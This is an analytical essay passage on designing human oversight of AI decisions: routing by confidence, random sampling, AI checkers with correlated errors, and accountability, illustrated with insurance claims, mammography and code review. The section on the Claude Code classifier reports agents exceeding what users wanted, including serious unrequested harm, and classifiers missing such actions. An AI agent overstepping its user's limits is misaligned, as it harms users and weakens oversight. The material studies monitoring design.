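Unaided practice may give somebody a worse result than the AI would have. Suppose a claims handler working alone gets 5% of claims wrong and the AI gets 2% wrong. With one practice day in ten, the handler would decide 308 claims a year alone and get about nine more wrong than the AI would have. The harm can be much greater in medicine. If the detection rates in the Swedish MASAI trial held elsewhere, screening 1,000 women without AI to keep radiologists in practice would miss about 1.4 cancers that AI-supported screening would have found.

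Much of this conflict disappears if the AI can check the work afterwards. The handler settles the claim alone, the AI compares the result with its own draft, and a colleague looks at any disagreement before the letter goes out. A radiologist can likewise read a scan unaided and consult the AI before anyone tells the patient the result. The handler gets practice and the customer still benefits from the AI, though with some delay. People might take less care if they know the AI will catch their mistakes, so the insurer should record the handler's first answer as well as the final one.

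A surgeon making a cut or a pilot landing a plane can't wait for a second opinion. Simulation is enough practice for such skills only if it requires the same judgement as the real task and people who do well in the simulation also do well at work. The insurer can test this by comparing handlers' scores on closed files with their accuracy on live claims. Closed files are probably enough for learning to spot a missing repair cost, but not for learning to question a distressed homeowner whose account keeps changing.

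When simulation is not enough, some practice on real people is hard to avoid, and medicine already accepts this when it trains new doctors. The FAA's approach of choosing favourable conditions reduces the risk, but people who practise only on easy cases may be no better prepared for hard ones. Supervision is a better safeguard, with an expert ready to take over and the AI available as soon as something looks wrong. Patients should also know that the doctor is practising and be able to refuse, because the practice mostly benefits patients who need the doctor when the AI fails.

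## Reviewing fewer cases: routing, sampling and automated checks

Staff have more time for unaided practice if they don't also have to review all 10,000 drafts a day. The insurer can route only some drafts to people, release drafts unread and examine a random sample later, or have a second AI system check the first. Each option saves a lot of labour, but most customers then receive a decision that no employee has read.

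### Choosing which drafts a person sees

A review is worth its cost when

chance the draft is wrong × catch rate × cost of a mistake > cost of the review

As before, a review costs €4 and reviewers catch 75% of errors. If a mistake does €100 of damage, including harm to the customer, review pays only when the draft has more than a 5.3% chance of being wrong. If a mistake does €50,000 of damage, as a wrongly refused fire claim might, review pays when that chance is above about 0.01%. The insurer would struggle to show that its AI is wrong less often than that, so people should review every such refusal, whatever confidence the AI reports.

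Mistakes also do less harm when somebody can undo them. The insurer can top up an underpaid windscreen claim if the customer complains, but it probably can't recover money from a fraudster or undo the harm to a family that spent the winter in a damp house. The insurer might therefore let the AI pay small claims and request documents on its own, but send large payments and all refusals to a person.

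The file usually shows what is at stake and whether a mistake would be reversible. It is much harder to know how likely a draft is to be wrong. Many AI systems report a confidence level, but this helps only if it is *calibrated*, meaning, for example, that about 90% of the drafts given 90% confidence are right. To check this, somebody has to establish the correct answers for a set of past claims.

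### An experiment on routing by confidence

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) developed a method for choosing which cases an AI should decide alone, and tested it on fact-checking. In the first stage, 1,501 people in the United States each judged whether 30 statements were true. Beside each statement they saw a calibrated AI estimate of the chance that it was true. They could look things up online, and they earned 35 cents for each correct answer plus a chance to win $20.

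The researchers used the answers to estimate V(x), the chance that a person judges correctly after seeing the AI's estimate x. An AI that follows its own estimate is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. To get the most answers right, the AI should decide alone whenever this probability exceeds V(x). At x = 50%, the AI alone would be right half the time and people were right 62% of the time, so people should decide. At x = 81%, people were right about 79% of the time and would have done slightly better by copying the AI. By this rule, the AI should decide alone when x is below 33% or above 69%.

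The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the estimate they see, not, for example, on which other cases the AI has taken. If that is roughly true, the researchers can predict how any routing policy will perform without testing it. They tested five policies on new participants, and each prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the actual result.

| Who decides | Accuracy | Average human time per statement |
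|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | None |
| People decide everything, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People decide everything, with the estimate | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without the estimate | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest with the estimate | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

Routing cut human time by more than half and also raised accuracy. Once the AI had decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its estimate on the others raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The effect was probably small because an estimate near 50% gives people very little information. When people had to decide every case, showing them the estimate raised accuracy by about 3.5 points.

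People did worse than the AI on cases where it was confident, mainly because they trusted their own judgement too much. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting people's distrust of the AI would add only 0.1. They note that an earlier study of professional radiologists found the opposite problem, so experienced claims handlers may not behave like these participants.

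The AI in the experiment was GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. The August 2026 version of the paper estimates what would change with GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming that people would respond to the new model's estimates as they did to GPT-4o's. The share of statements that should go to people falls from 45.5% to 13.9%, and the advantage of routing over letting the AI decide everything falls from 2.3 points to 0.4. Even that small advantage is uncertain, because when the researchers examined 20 of the new model's supposed errors, 12 came from wrong or ambiguous answers in the database.

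An insurer shouldn't copy the 69% cut-off, because the policy maximises average accuracy, while an insurer needs to limit how many of the released decisions are wrong. At x = 70%, the policy lets the AI decide a statement because people would do no better, even though three in ten such decisions will be wrong. For a refused fire claim, the insurer would want more evidence or a better reviewer.

### Using expert evaluations to set the threshold

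Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, show how to set a release threshold that satisfies such a limit. In their workflow, one AI model writes an answer and a second scores it between 0 and 1 and gives feedback. If the score is too low, the first model tries again. A release rule sets a minimum score and a maximum number of attempts, and any task that doesn't reach the score within those attempts goes to a person.

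Before the organisation relies on a rule, experts evaluate a set of answers that the rule would have released. If the organisation tolerates an error rate of 5%, it calculates how likely it would be to see so few errors if the true rate were 5% or more, and approves the rule if that probability is low enough. It tests many rules at once and adjusts for the chance that one passes by luck. It then uses the approved rule that releases the most answers, or sends every answer to people if no rule passes.

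Cho and Sun tried this on 8,495 questions about financial reports. They used their corrected version of the dataset's answers in place of live expert evaluations and allowed a 10% chance of wrongly approving a rule. The AI scores alone were a poor guide. Releasing an answer after five consecutive scores of at least 0.95 automated 76.9% of the questions, but 5.7% of the released answers were wrong. Requiring three consecutive perfect scores met the limit but automated only 1.3%.

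With expert evaluations, average automation rose from 2.5% after 1,000 evaluations to 24.2% after 5,000, and only about 1.2% of the released answers were wrong. The AI did not improve between those points. The rule eventually approved, which released the first answer to get a perfect score within ten attempts, was available from the start and would have automated about 25%. But 1,000 evaluations provided enough evidence to approve it in only 3 of 30 trials, compared with 29 of 30 for 5,000 evaluations.

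This may be a good investment for an insurer. If experts settle 5,000 claims from scratch at €20 each, the evaluations cost €100,000. Releasing a quarter of the 10,000 daily drafts without review saves €10,000 a day, so the insurer recovers this cost in ten working days. However, only 2% of its drafts are wrong, so a 5% limit would be useless, and a stricter limit takes more evidence. In Cho and Sun's simulations, the number of evaluations needed rose from 600 to 16,300 as the gap between the true error rate and the limit shrank from five percentage points to one.

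The guarantee also holds only while the AI and the mix of cases stay the same. A software update or a winter of unusual floods could make the old evaluations misleading, so experts would need to do new ones. This work at least gives them some practice, because they judge ordinary claims as well as difficult ones.

### Measuring people and AI together

Two AI systems with the same accuracy can need very different amounts of human review. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, propose a framework for measuring this, called Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment (READY). It measures the reliability of the whole configuration as

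c × a + (1 − c) × r

where c is the share of cases the organisation accepts without review, a is the share of those that are right, and r is the chance that a case sent to a person ends up right. If an insurer accepts 80% of drafts unread, 98% of those are right and people get 90% of the others right, reliability is 96.4%.

An organisation chooses the reliability it needs. It uses one set of cases to look for the cheapest routing policy that reaches this target, then tests that policy unchanged on a second set. The policy qualifies only if the lower end of the 95% confidence range for its reliability is at or above the target. This guards against choosing a policy that did well by luck.

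Chatrath and colleagues applied READY to 16 AI systems and 750 audits of patient records. One audit asked whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Without human review, GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of the cases used to choose the policies and Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. Sonnet 5's stated confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones, so reviewers spent less time on answers that were already right.

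Routing works badly when an AI gives nearly every answer the same confidence. Some Gemini models stated 100% confidence on up to 73% of cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values and could qualify only if every case went to a person. Coarse values also make comparisons at a single target unreliable. Qwen-3.7-Plus had a better confidence signal than MiniMax-M3 but needed almost twice as much review because its nearest available threshold overshot the target.

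No clinicians reviewed cases for this study. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that people would get 90% of the cases sent to them right, which may be optimistic given how people behave when they review AI output. They report that Sonnet 5's policy would still qualify if people got only 68% right, while GPT-5.4's would require at least 81%. An insurer could use planted errors and reworked claims to find out whether its own reviewers are accurate enough.

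### Confident mistakes

Routing by confidence can't catch a mistake that the AI makes confidently. In the insurer's original arrangement, the 1,000 claims sent to reviewers included 120 of the 200 wrong drafts. The other 80 would have reached customers even if the reviewers had been perfect. The same problem appears on a larger scale in the READY results, where, by the formula, about 16% of the audits that Sonnet 5's policy accepted without review were wrong.

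Confident mistakes may also come in groups. If the AI misreads an exclusion for gradual leaks, it may make the same mistake with high confidence in every such claim. Reviewers don't see any of these claims, so they can't report the pattern. Routing by stakes helps a little, because large refusals go to a person regardless of the AI's confidence, but a thousand small underpayments would still go out without review.

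When no one reviews a claim, the manager who set the review threshold should answer for the decision on the insurer's behalf. That manager needs a record of the AI's confidence, the threshold in force that day and the evidence for that threshold. The record shows why no one reviewed the claim, but not why the insurer refused to pay for this particular house. Someone still has to open the file when the homeowner complains, and the law may treat the original refusal as a solely automated decision.

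Of the drafts sent to reviewers, 12% are wrong (120 in 1,000), compared with 2% of all drafts. The higher error rate should make it easier for reviewers to stay alert, and they also get practice on difficult claims. But they no longer see the ordinary claims on which newcomers used to learn, and as the AI improves, they see fewer difficult ones too.

### Sampling the cases nobody saw

The insurer can look for mistakes the AI made confidently by having experts rework a random sample of released claims. Every released claim then has the same chance of being checked, however confident the AI was. The experts should decide each claim before they see the AI's draft, so that the draft doesn't influence their decision.

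A simple formula shows what a clean sample is worth. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n randomly chosen claims is

(1 − p)ⁿ

This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. If an expert finds no errors in n claims, the insurer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. Cho and Sun's test for a single release rule reduces to the same calculation when the experts find no errors.

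| Claims sampled, with no errors found | Error rate this supports | Cost at €20 a claim |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | Below 1% | €6,000 |
| 3,000 | Below 0.1% | €60,000 |
| 30,000 | Below 0.01% | €600,000 |

Guaranteeing a maximum error rate ten times lower costs ten times as much, even though the AI is cheaper to run than the experts. The maximum is also higher if the sample contains errors. Three errors in 300 claims suggest an error rate of 1%, but the insurer could only say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 2.6%.

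The rule assumes that experts find every error in the sample. If they catch only 75%, a clean sample of 300 supports a limit of 1.3% instead of 1%. The rule also assumes that the insurer doesn't keep drawing samples until it gets a clean one. With a true error rate of 1%, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of ten samples would be clean.

An average can hide a serious problem in a small group of claims. If fires account for one in a hundred released claims, a sample of 300 will contain about three of them, and finding no errors in those three is almost no evidence that fire claims are handled correctly. The insurer would need a sample of 300 fire claims to support a limit of 1% for fires. If it releases 20 fire claims a day, it would have to rework every one for three weeks.

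Sampling can also reveal changes in the error rate. Suppose the insurer releases 9,000 drafts a day and experts rework 90 of them, which takes about six people. If 80 of the released drafts are wrong, the experts will find roughly one error a day. If a software update triples the error rate, they will find two or three a day, and somebody should notice within a week or two. When the experts find a misread exclusion, the insurer can search for other claims that depended on the same clause and correct those too.

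Customers whose claims aren't sampled get no direct protection. Even an error rate of 0.1% means nine wrong decisions a day among 9,000 released drafts, or about 2,000 a year. The expert can answer only for the 90 claims they reworked. Whoever decided that 0.1% was acceptable should answer for the rest and be able to explain why the insurer didn't pay for more checking.

Of the three methods, sampling gives people the best practice, because they settle a representative mix of claims without help, but it doesn't give them much. If the insurer shared the 90 claims among 143 people, each would settle about three a week. The insurer could give newcomers a larger share and have an expert check their answers, but their mistakes would make the error estimate less reliable until the expert corrected them.

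### AI that checks AI

A second AI system can check every draft before release at a much lower cost than a person. The Claude Code classifier that Anthropic made the default in August 2026 works this way, and is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. When it blocks an action, the agent usually tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, decisions go back to the user. In October 2026 Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps.

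Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the general design of an earlier version. Harmless actions, such as reading a file, skip the check. A quick first stage errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second stage reconsiders the actions the first flags. The second stage cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% of ordinary actions, but it also let more bad actions through. The full system missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent went beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true figure could be from about 9% to 30%.

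In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. The company wrote that switching to the classifier would arguably be a step backwards for someone who carefully approves each action by hand. It still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Few people are that careful, as the experiment with 1,053 testers showed. Anthropic also compared sessions from real use in May and June 2026, using only those that its safety monitoring had flagged and whose account holders had agreed to the use of their data. An AI model graded how much harm each session had done and how clearly the user had asked for it. Serious harm meant damage at least as bad as deleting records from a live database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 2.4% of the flagged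 sessions with the classifier and 6.3% of those with manual approval.

This is encouraging, but the comparison wasn't controlled. Users chose which mode to work in, so one group may have had more careful users. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If monitoring had flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of automated ones, serious harm would have been slightly more common overall with the classifier (0.072% against 0.063%). There is no particular reason to think this happened, and the comparison might even understate the classifier's benefit, since sessions without interruptions can run longer and include more actions. A more basic concern is that an AI did the grading. If it misses the same kinds of harm as the classifier, the results won't include those cases.

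### Why two AI checks are worth less than they seem

A checker that misses 20% of wrong drafts would let through 40 of the insurer's 200 wrong drafts a day. A second checker that also misses 20% would let through eight of those 40 if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's. But if both checkers misread the same handwritten invoices, the second will miss many of the drafts that the first one missed.

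Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact relationship. If the checkers miss shares m₁ and m₂ of the wrong drafts, the share that both miss is

m₁m₂ + ρ × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are unrelated and, for two checkers with the same miss rate, 1 if they are identical.

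| Correlation between misses (ρ) | Wrong drafts that both checkers miss, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8 |
| 0.3 | 18 |
| 0.6 | 27 |
| 1 | 40 |

A correlation of 0.3 is realistic. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 openly available models judge the same true and false claims, and most of the models' average correlations were between about 0.25 and 0.4. At 0.3, the second checker still more than halves the number of missed drafts. But an insurer that multiplied the two miss rates would expect to send eight wrong letters a day and would actually send 18.

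Choosing the second checker from another developer helps only a little. In one test by Gorbett and colleagues, which read the models' judgements from their internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and in another version of the test it rose slightly. If the second checker is more independent but less accurate, the loss of accuracy can easily cancel out the benefit. Adding many more checkers doesn't solve the problem either. Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding that a panel of nine leading AI judges provided about as much independent information as two.

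When one AI model checks another, confident mistakes are the hardest to catch. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared large language models with much cheaper AI classifiers that give a verdict without written reasoning. Where one of these classifiers was most confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time. If their errors had been unrelated, they would have agreed about half the time. Letting the classifier decide easy cases and a language model decide the rest saved a lot of money, but raised accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge.

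The problem may grow as AI improves. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different developers.

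Some of this agreement may be harmless. If an answer key is wrong, good models will all be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer, as may have happened with some of GPT-5.6 Sol's supposed errors in fact-checking. Rao and Callison-Burch also note that noisy human ratings could explain part of the pattern on their graded scales. But it would be risky for an insurer to assume that agreement between models on its own claims is harmless without having experts review some of those claims.

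Checks can be more independent if they use different information. A program that looks up whether it hailed on the date of the claim can't repeat a language model's misreading of an invoice. Gorbett and colleagues suggest another check that works without knowing the correct answers, by giving the same models a statement and its opposite. If both models agree that the policy covers the damage and also agree that it doesn't, they must both have made a mistake. This check misses cases where both models are consistently wrong. For written answers, it exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors, depending on the test.

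An automated checker can't be held accountable for what it lets through, so whoever decided to rely on it must be. At Garner Health, one of the companies that use Anthropic's classifier, administrators made it the default for all 550 employees. It would be unfair to blame an employee there for an action they neither saw nor chose to leave to the classifier. When the AI that drafts and the AI that checks come from different vendors, each vendor may blame the other. The insurer should decide in advance who investigates, and record which version of each system handled the claim. Catalini and colleagues expect underwriting (a promise to bear the losses from unreviewed output) to become a valuable service in its own right.

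AI checking also takes away the most practice. Suppose the insurer's checker catches 160 of the 200 wrong drafts and wrongly flags 0.4% of the 9,800 good ones. People then receive about 199 claims a day, which would take three reviewers instead of 143. Four in five of those drafts are wrong, so the reviewers may start rejecting drafts as automatically as others approve them. They also learn only about the mistakes that the checker can detect. If experts rework a random sample of the claims that the checker passed, they regain some ordinary practice and may find mistakes that the drafting system makes and the checker misses.

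## Control designs compared on all three requirements

An insurer can combine routing, sampling and AI checking. The table starts with people approving every draft, replaces that with routing, then adds a random sample, an AI checker and practice without AI, one at a time. The numbers are illustrative and, as before, based on 10,000 claims a day, 200 wrong drafts and seven-hour working days.

| Design | Hours a day | Staff | Wrong decisions released | Who can answer for a released claim | Practice that remains |
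|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. People approve every draft | 1,000 | 143 | 160 | The reviewer, at least on paper | Reading drafts of every kind, nearly all of them right |
| B. People review only the riskiest 1,000 | 200 | 29 | 102 | The reviewer if there was one, otherwise the manager who owns the routing rule | Judging difficult drafts |
| C. Add a random 2% of the other 9,000 | 236 | 34 | About 101 | The same people, but the manager can now say how often unread drafts are wrong | Difficult drafts and a few ordinary ones |
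| D. Add an AI checker | 296 | 43 | About 80 | The same people, and the manager also answers for relying on the checker | Difficult drafts, a few ordinary ones and those the checker flags |
| E. Add 500 claims a day settled without AI | 546 | 78 | About 80 | The same people as with the checker | All of the above, plus settling claims from scratch |

When people approve everything, they spend six minutes on each draft and catch 20% of the errors. In the other designs, they spend 12 minutes on each draft they read and catch 70% of the errors in those drafts. The riskiest 1,000 drafts contain 140 errors, of which reviewers catch 98. The insurer releases the 42 they miss and the 60 in drafts that nobody reads. The sample gives reviewers another 180 drafts a day. The AI checker sends them 300 more drafts containing 30 errors, of which they catch 21. The 500 practice claims take 30 minutes each.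 The table includes no effect of practice on errors, though comparing the handlers' answers with the AI's drafts might catch about four more a day.

Both catch rates are guesses. A rate of 20% is plausible for people who read every draft, because they see 49 good ones for each bad one, and the testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Among the riskiest 1,000 drafts, one in seven is wrong, so reviewers have more reason to look closely.

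### When approving everything would work better

If reviewers who read everything caught 60% of the errors, the insurer would release 80 errors, the same as with the AI checker but with 100 more staff. If they caught 70%, it would release 60, the fewest of any design. At €40 an hour, the extra staff would cost about €28,000 a day, or €1,400 for each of the 20 additional errors caught. That could be worth paying if the average error does more than €1,400 of harm and reviewers do stay alert.

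Routing also has to select drafts that contain errors. If it picked 1,000 drafts at random, they would contain about 20 errors and reviewers would catch at most 14, so the insurer would release more errors than if people approved every draft. To release fewer errors than full approval, routing has to send reviewers at least 58 of the 200 errors.

Reviewers can also turn good drafts into bad decisions. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a rule that accounts for this by comparing the chance of an error before and after review. When people must approve every draft, review lowers that chance from 2% to 1.6%, so a review costing €4 a draft pays only if an error costs more than €1,000. If reviewers also spoil one in every 245 good drafts, they create as many errors as they remove, and review isn't worthwhile however much an error costs. Reviewers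 who see only the riskiest 1,000 drafts would have to spoil about one good draft in nine to create as many errors as they remove.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) makes a similar comparison using records of real errors in SNAP, the American food assistance programme. From October 2027, states will have to pay part of the cost of benefits if their payment error rate is 6% or more, and many states therefore want to check cases before paying. In the simulations, it cost about seven times as much to review cases in order of statistical risk as to combine risk scores with AI that flags specific discrepancies.

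Much of this advantage comes from the assumptions. In the simulation, checking a flag takes five minutes, 80% of flags are real, and reviewers correct 80% of those, so they correct nearly eight errors an hour. Without flags, checking one part of a case, such as earned income, takes ten minutes and succeeds half the time, so reviewers would correct only three parts an hour on average even if every part contained an error. The advantage persisted across a wide range of assumptions, but Chohlas-Wood simulated the flags rather than testing an AI system. The simulated AI also can't flag income that an applicant never disclosed.

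For the insurer, an AI checker that points to the suspicious invoice may be much more useful than one that only sends the file to a person. If this cut the review of each of the 300 flagged drafts from 12 minutes to five, the insurer would need 38 staff instead of 43.

### Answering for a rule instead of a case

The manager who owns the routing rule is accountable for releasing any claim that nobody has read. With routing alone, that manager has no good evidence about the 9,000 unread drafts and learns of errors mostly from customer complaints.

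Reviewing a random sample is a poor way to catch errors. It finds less than one a day, at a cost of about €1,700 each, compared with about €80 for reviewing the riskiest drafts. But it lets the manager answer for the rule by providing an estimate of the error rate. Over 20 working days, reviewers would read 3,600 of these drafts and find about 17 of the 24 errors in them. If the manager knows that reviewers catch 70% of errors, the estimated error rate is about 0.7%, with a plausible range of 0.4% to 1.1%. A manager who assumed they caught every error would report 0.5%.

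The manager also needs good records. Darapaneni and colleagues note that people over the loop need a record of the system's actions as well as its predictions. For the insurer, those actions are the letters the system sent and the payments it made. Statistical methods can't determine who should be accountable. Cho and Sun use expert evaluations to set release thresholds, but they leave authorisation, accountability and auditability to future work.

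Different people can be accountable for different kinds of failure under the same rule. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three groups: people trained to take over from the AI, experts who judge single outputs, and specialists in technical faults. At the insurer, the manager could answer for the threshold, a claims expert for the way staff handle an appeal, and an engineer for an untested software update.

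The law may require a person to make some decisions individually, even if someone is already accountable for the rule used to make them. This may apply to decisions covered by California's rule on denials of care or the GDPR's limits on automated decisions. Suppose the insurer must have a person decide every refusal, and 500 refusals a day currently go out unread. At 12 minutes each, they would take another 100 hours a day. With the AI checker, the insurer would then need 57 staff instead of 43, still far fewer than 143.

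Even when somebody reads the claim, their signature may be poor evidence of how the decision was made. The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) points out that AI may already have ranked the options, summarised the evidence and set the default. It recommends recording both this influence and the name of the person who approved the result. For a disputed refusal, the insurer should therefore keep the summary the reviewer saw.

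### The practice that disappears with routing

Efficient routing reduces the number of people who could take over if the AI failed. At 14 claims each per day, the 143 people who approve everything could settle about 2,000 claims a day by hand during an outage, assuming they still know how. The 43 people who work with the AI checker could settle about 600. The insurer lost most of its emergency capacity when it stopped needing so many reviewers, perhaps without ever deciding to give it up.

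The 500 practice claims take 250 hours and cost €10,000 a day, and the table shows no reduction in errors from them. A manager who compares designs only by errors caught per euro will therefore never include the practice claims.

How much practice the insurer should pay for depends on what the practice is for. Practising on 500 claims a day takes nearly half of the staff's time, which is justified mainly if the insurer wants a reserve for outages. If it only wants reviewers to stay able to judge drafts, one practice day in ten would cover about 66 claims a day and require four people on top of the 43. Nobody has established that this would be enough, but it makes the choice much less stark than it appears in the table.

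### Software: approving the source of a change

Software teams have gone far in adopting routing and AI checking. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a company that sells AI code review. In the survey, 45% called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 47% said their organisations relied on AI agents to review code that those agents had written. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.

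Meta uses a system called RADAR to decide which code changes can go live without a human reviewer. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga et al., 2026) reports that RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and released over 331,000. Most AI-written changes must come from an approved source, have a low predicted risk and pass an AI review. Approved changes then wait for a set period in which a person can still reject them.

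People give much of their approval before the changes exist. Some scripts make one fully specified change throughout the code, such as reorganising imports. Once people have approved such a script, its changes need no separate AI review. Meta also uses "runbooks", sets of instructions for an AI agent. To qualify, a runbook needs a 60-day record with no production incidents, few reversals and few rejections by people. RADAR also caps how many changes each runbook can release in a day, which limits the damage a faulty one can do before somebody notices.

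Meta keeps some accountability with individuals. Engineers can use automated review for code they submit themselves only if they belong to an on-call rotation, the group that responds when software fails. RADAR also doesn't release changes to code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US financial reporting law.

Changes that RADAR reviewed had a third of the reversal rate and a fiftieth of the production incident rate of other changes. RADAR selects low-risk changes, so these differences are not good evidence that automated review works better than human review. Adams and colleagues report that safety didn't worsen when Meta let the safest 50% of changes qualify under the risk score, up from the safest 25%. This comparison is more informative, though other parts of the system may have changed at the same time.

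Anthropic's Claude Code team goes further in one respect, because AI writes about 90% of the product's code and also reviews every proposed change. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) explains that a classifier then sets the number of human approvers at zero, one or two, depending on the risk. Some parts of the code always need a human approver. Anthropic had said in an earlier announcement, *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, that its AI reviewer wouldn't approve changes because "that's still a human call".

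The team aims to minimize human review time without increasing reversals or incidents. Between June and September 2026, the number of merged changes more than doubled, while the share that developers reversed fell by over 40%. The team made many changes to its process, so it's hard to tell how much the risk classifier contributed to these results.

Wang's principle for accountability is "You land it, you own it", meaning that whoever merges a change is responsible for it. This works better in software than it would at the insurer, because a developer chooses to make a change, can watch what it does and can often undo it within minutes. The insurer's staff did not choose to receive the claim for the burned-down house, and a wrong refusal is much harder to undo.

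In the blog post *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the developer paddo (2026) objects that the reviewers in Anthropic's process are all Claude and may share blind spots. paddo looked at 51 cases in which another company's model reviewed a change that Claude had already reviewed, and in 29 of them the second model found a serious bug. This is weak evidence about how often this happens, since 12 of the 29 cases came from one large change, some code had changed between the two reviews, and Claude judged which findings were real. But it is a good reason for a team to try a second model on its own code.

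Neither company's safety figures directly measure what developers still understand. Wang names shared understanding of the code as one of code review's two purposes, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the team's claim that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the tool. Adams and colleagues consider the loss of knowledge-sharing acceptable so far, because the changes RADAR handles are unlike those that people usually review, but they warn that this may change as automation spreads.

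People may not need to understand every line of code. *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (Stolze and Strässle, 2026) reports interviews with five software practitioners, who all rejected full autonomy. One settled for being able to diagnose and reconstruct the system when necessary. Another said that a short-lived prototype might need no line-by-line understanding, but that moving a database required understanding every statement. Two worried that this kind of oversight might not be sustainable, especially for less experienced developers. Five interviews can't show how common these views are, but the same worry arises at the insurer, where newcomers would have to judge a system they had never learned to build or repair.

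### Breast screening: one reader or none

Breast screening in much of Europe already uses a more demanding version of full approval. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and a consensus process usually follows if they disagree or both find something suspicious (*How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*). Chae (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* that this effectively doubles the labour, even though the vast majority of examinations are negative.

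In the Swedish MASAI trial, a radiologist still read every examination. The AI software sent low- and intermediate-risk examinations to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% went to one. That averages about 1.1 readings per examination instead of two, a 45% reduction, which is close to the 44% the trial measured. Screening with AI also found more cancers. Most of the additional ones were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* interprets as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis.

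This is the best evidence here that an organisation can save a lot of labour and still have a person answer for each case. But somebody also has to answer for the choice of threshold, because it determines which women get a second reader. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* points out that the operator sets the workload saving by choosing the threshold, so the saving isn't a property of the technology. Whether AI leads doctors to call more women back also seems to depend on the threshold and on how the programme resolves disagreements.

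A programme that starts with two readers per examination can save at most 50% of readings if one radiologist still reads every examination. Chae describes a Norwegian proposal that would save about 70%, so at least 40% of examinations would have no human reader. In a retrospective test on 30,724 examinations, the proposal would have missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. No radiologist could explain to a woman with one of these cancers why her result was negative, and the programme could explain only why it accepted the threshold for leaving examinations without a human reader.

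A much larger trial in the United Kingdom keeps a person on each case. It is testing AI in place of the second mammogram reader for 700,000 women at 30 sites, according to *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026).

Screening can also preserve unaided practice more cheaply than the insurer can. In another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, radiologists read the images without seeing the AI's results, so their daily work was also unaided practice. Radiologists in MASAI had the AI's support while they read. In ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and called back 4% fewer women, according to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*.

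The insurer can't easily copy this. A radiologist has to look at the image whether or not the AI has read it first, so hiding the AI's result may add little time. A claims handler saves time mainly because the AI has written the draft, so hiding it until the handler has settled the claim would turn a 12-minute review into 30 minutes of work.

### Where people belong

One of two competing prescriptions is to automate openly and put people only where they improve the result. The position paper *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* argues that the human role "must be redesigned rather than defended", with people moving into specification, verification and oversight. It acknowledges that this shift is so far barely visible in labour-market data. Wang similarly thinks it is better to ask what could go wrong and which check would catch it than to ask whether a person read the code.

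The other proposal is to keep human judgement in every consequential decision. Akwaowo, who works on automation at Royal Mail Group, warns about systems that approve or reject claims within seconds without proper validation, and wants people to treat AI output as an input to a decision. Queen's University's *Human-in-the-Loop Is Not a Technical Detail. It's an Ethical Position* calls keeping people in the loop a moral decision, not a design choice to optimise. In it, neuroradiologist Benjamin Kwan says we should never replace the human in decisions about trainee doctors' progress.

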